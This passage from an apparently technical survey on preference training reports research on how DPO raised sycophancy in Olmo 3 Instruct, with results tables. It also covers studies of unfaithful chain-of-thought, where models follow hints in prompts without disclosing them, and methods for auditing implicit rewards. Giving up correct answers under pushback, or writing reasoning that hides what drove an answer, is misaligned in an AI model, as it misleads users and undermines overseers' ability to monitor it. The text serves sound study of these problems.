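Teachers can also differ in how readily they give in to a user. Blank and colleagues measured this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The user then objected with one of eleven messages, such as "Are you sure?", none of which named another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model abandoned its correct answer.

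For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. Almost half of the DPO data were delta learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B's answers were chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 38%, while training on the pairs ranked by a GPT judge gave 21%.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 versions of the model on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). The table gives some of the results, with rates in percent.

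| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | 6.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Olmo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Olmo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

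The most sycophantic teacher, Olmo 2 7B, produced a much less sycophantic student than Qwen3-32B did, so the contrast between teachers matters more than the chosen teacher's rate of sycophancy. The last row uses the original pairs with the labels swapped. This is not a remedy, since it lowered the student's MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

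The log-ratio doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet preferring the 14B model's answers raised the student's rate to 24.5%, while preferring the 4B model's answers lowered it to 6.6%. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models probably contributes.

DPO's implicit reward explains how a small difference can grow. With delta learning pairs, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the teachers' probabilities, which for giving in is roughly the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates. Given these rates and β = 1, the formula for DPO's optimal policy multiplies the student's odds of giving in by about 26. A student that starts at 12.5% would end at 79%, or at 0.5% with the labels swapped. The measured rates were 38% and 0.6%, so the formula predicts the direction correctly but overstates the increase.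 The formula also applies to each prompt separately, and the data contained almost no conversations of this kind. The effect must therefore have spread from ordinary prompts through the shared weights, but the study doesn't identify how.

The preference pairs did not appear to favour answers that agreed with the user. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and only 11 pairs included a factual correction by the user. A language model judge classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected answers as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

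Removing 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy did not make the model less sycophantic. Training on a random sample of 10,000 delta learning pairs barely raised the sycophancy rate, to 14%, but training on 75,000 raised it to 31%. The preference signal behind the sycophancy therefore seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Six other preference losses also raised the rate, to 34% with KTO, 39% with SimPO, 42% with IPO, 44% with ORPO, and 32% and 45% with two versions of anchored preference optimisation. The 45% figure is doubtful because almost half of that model's second answers were unreadable. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate to only 21%, less than half the increase from DPO.

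DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3 8B, where a judge selected the preference pairs from many models' answers, the rate fell from 11% to 7% at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues used answers from the two Qwen models instead, it rose to 27%. They recommend choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates, and having a judge select from a large pool of models can approximate this.

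DPO's effect also depends on the form of the objection. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO could barely increase that rate.

Blank and colleagues studied Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, not Olmo 3 Think. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the Instruct pairs use the same pool of prompts as the Think pairs but have no thinking text. The Think pairs come from the same two Qwen models, so the effect could occur in Olmo 3 Think too. Not all the changes in Olmo 3 Instruct were harmful. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that the DPO stage increased both the number of factually supported claims in the 7B model's answers and the number of refusals.

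### Whether the written reasoning reflects the real one

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model can write out a correct calculation and still have taken its answer from a hint in the prompt.

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K, using 1,200 preference pairs for DPO and a similar number of problems, with four answers to each, for GRPO. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 in two ways. One model estimated whether the written reasoning logically implied the reference explanation, and another, Gemma 3 27B, rated the reasoning's coherence and correctness.

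| | 1.5B, DPO | 1.5B, GRPO | 14B, DPO | 14B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 31.5 | 25.0 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Implies the reference explanation | 0.313 | 0.476 | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| Judge's rating | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.576 | 0.748 |

At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored clearly higher on both measures with almost the same accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO's written reasoning reflects the model's decision process more faithfully. But both measures assess the quality of the text, not whether the reasoning influenced the answer, so a model could choose its answer first, then write a perfect solution and get full marks.

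The comparison of the training methods is also weak. The test had only 200 questions. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 16.5% with DPO and 5.5% with GRPO, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to unsuitable settings. GRPO's reward covered format and numerical consistency as well as the answer, so the two methods had different training signals.

A more direct test adds a hint to the prompt, then checks whether the model follows the hint and discloses doing so. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) applied this test to successive versions of Olmo 3 Think 32B. Among answers that followed a hint, the share that did not disclose it was lowest after SFT and slightly higher after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase. However, the model also followed hints less often after DPO, so the share of all answers that were misleading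 could still have fallen. For example, if the model followed 20% of hints and did not disclose 30% of those cases, 6% of its answers would be misleading. If it followed 10% and did not disclose 40%, only 4% would be.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the same model family. It found that the models' explanations became more useful for predicting their behaviour over post-training, in both the Think and Instruct versions. An explanation can help with prediction and still leave out a hint, so the two findings are compatible.

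The choice of preference pairs also affects faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that using DPO to target faithfulness measures improved scores on those measures. DPO therefore doesn't inherently make reasoning less faithful.

### Auditing what a model learned to prefer

An auditor can examine a separate reward model before and after the policy is trained. The auditor can edit an answer, for instance by removing its headings, and see how the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores and uses such edits to test the explanations.

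DPO produces no separate reward model, but an auditor can examine the implicit reward instead. This requires both the policy and the reference model, so the final policy alone is not enough. The implicit reward can also perform poorly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle varied preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B averaged 55.4%, compared with 70.0% for an explicit reward model of similar size.

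Implicit rewards can reveal incorrect labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracked these rewards during DPO training of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Late in training, the average reward margin was +0.72 for clean pairs and −0.22 for pairs with confirmed label errors.

Such a check would probably miss the sycophancy in Olmo 3 Instruct, because the individual pairs looked sound and the stronger answer was usually better. A reward model trained on the same pairs might have learned the same bias, and Blank and colleagues did not test whether the bias would have been easier to find in a reward model. The behaviour of the two teachers did predict the problem, and a developer can measure that behaviour before training begins.
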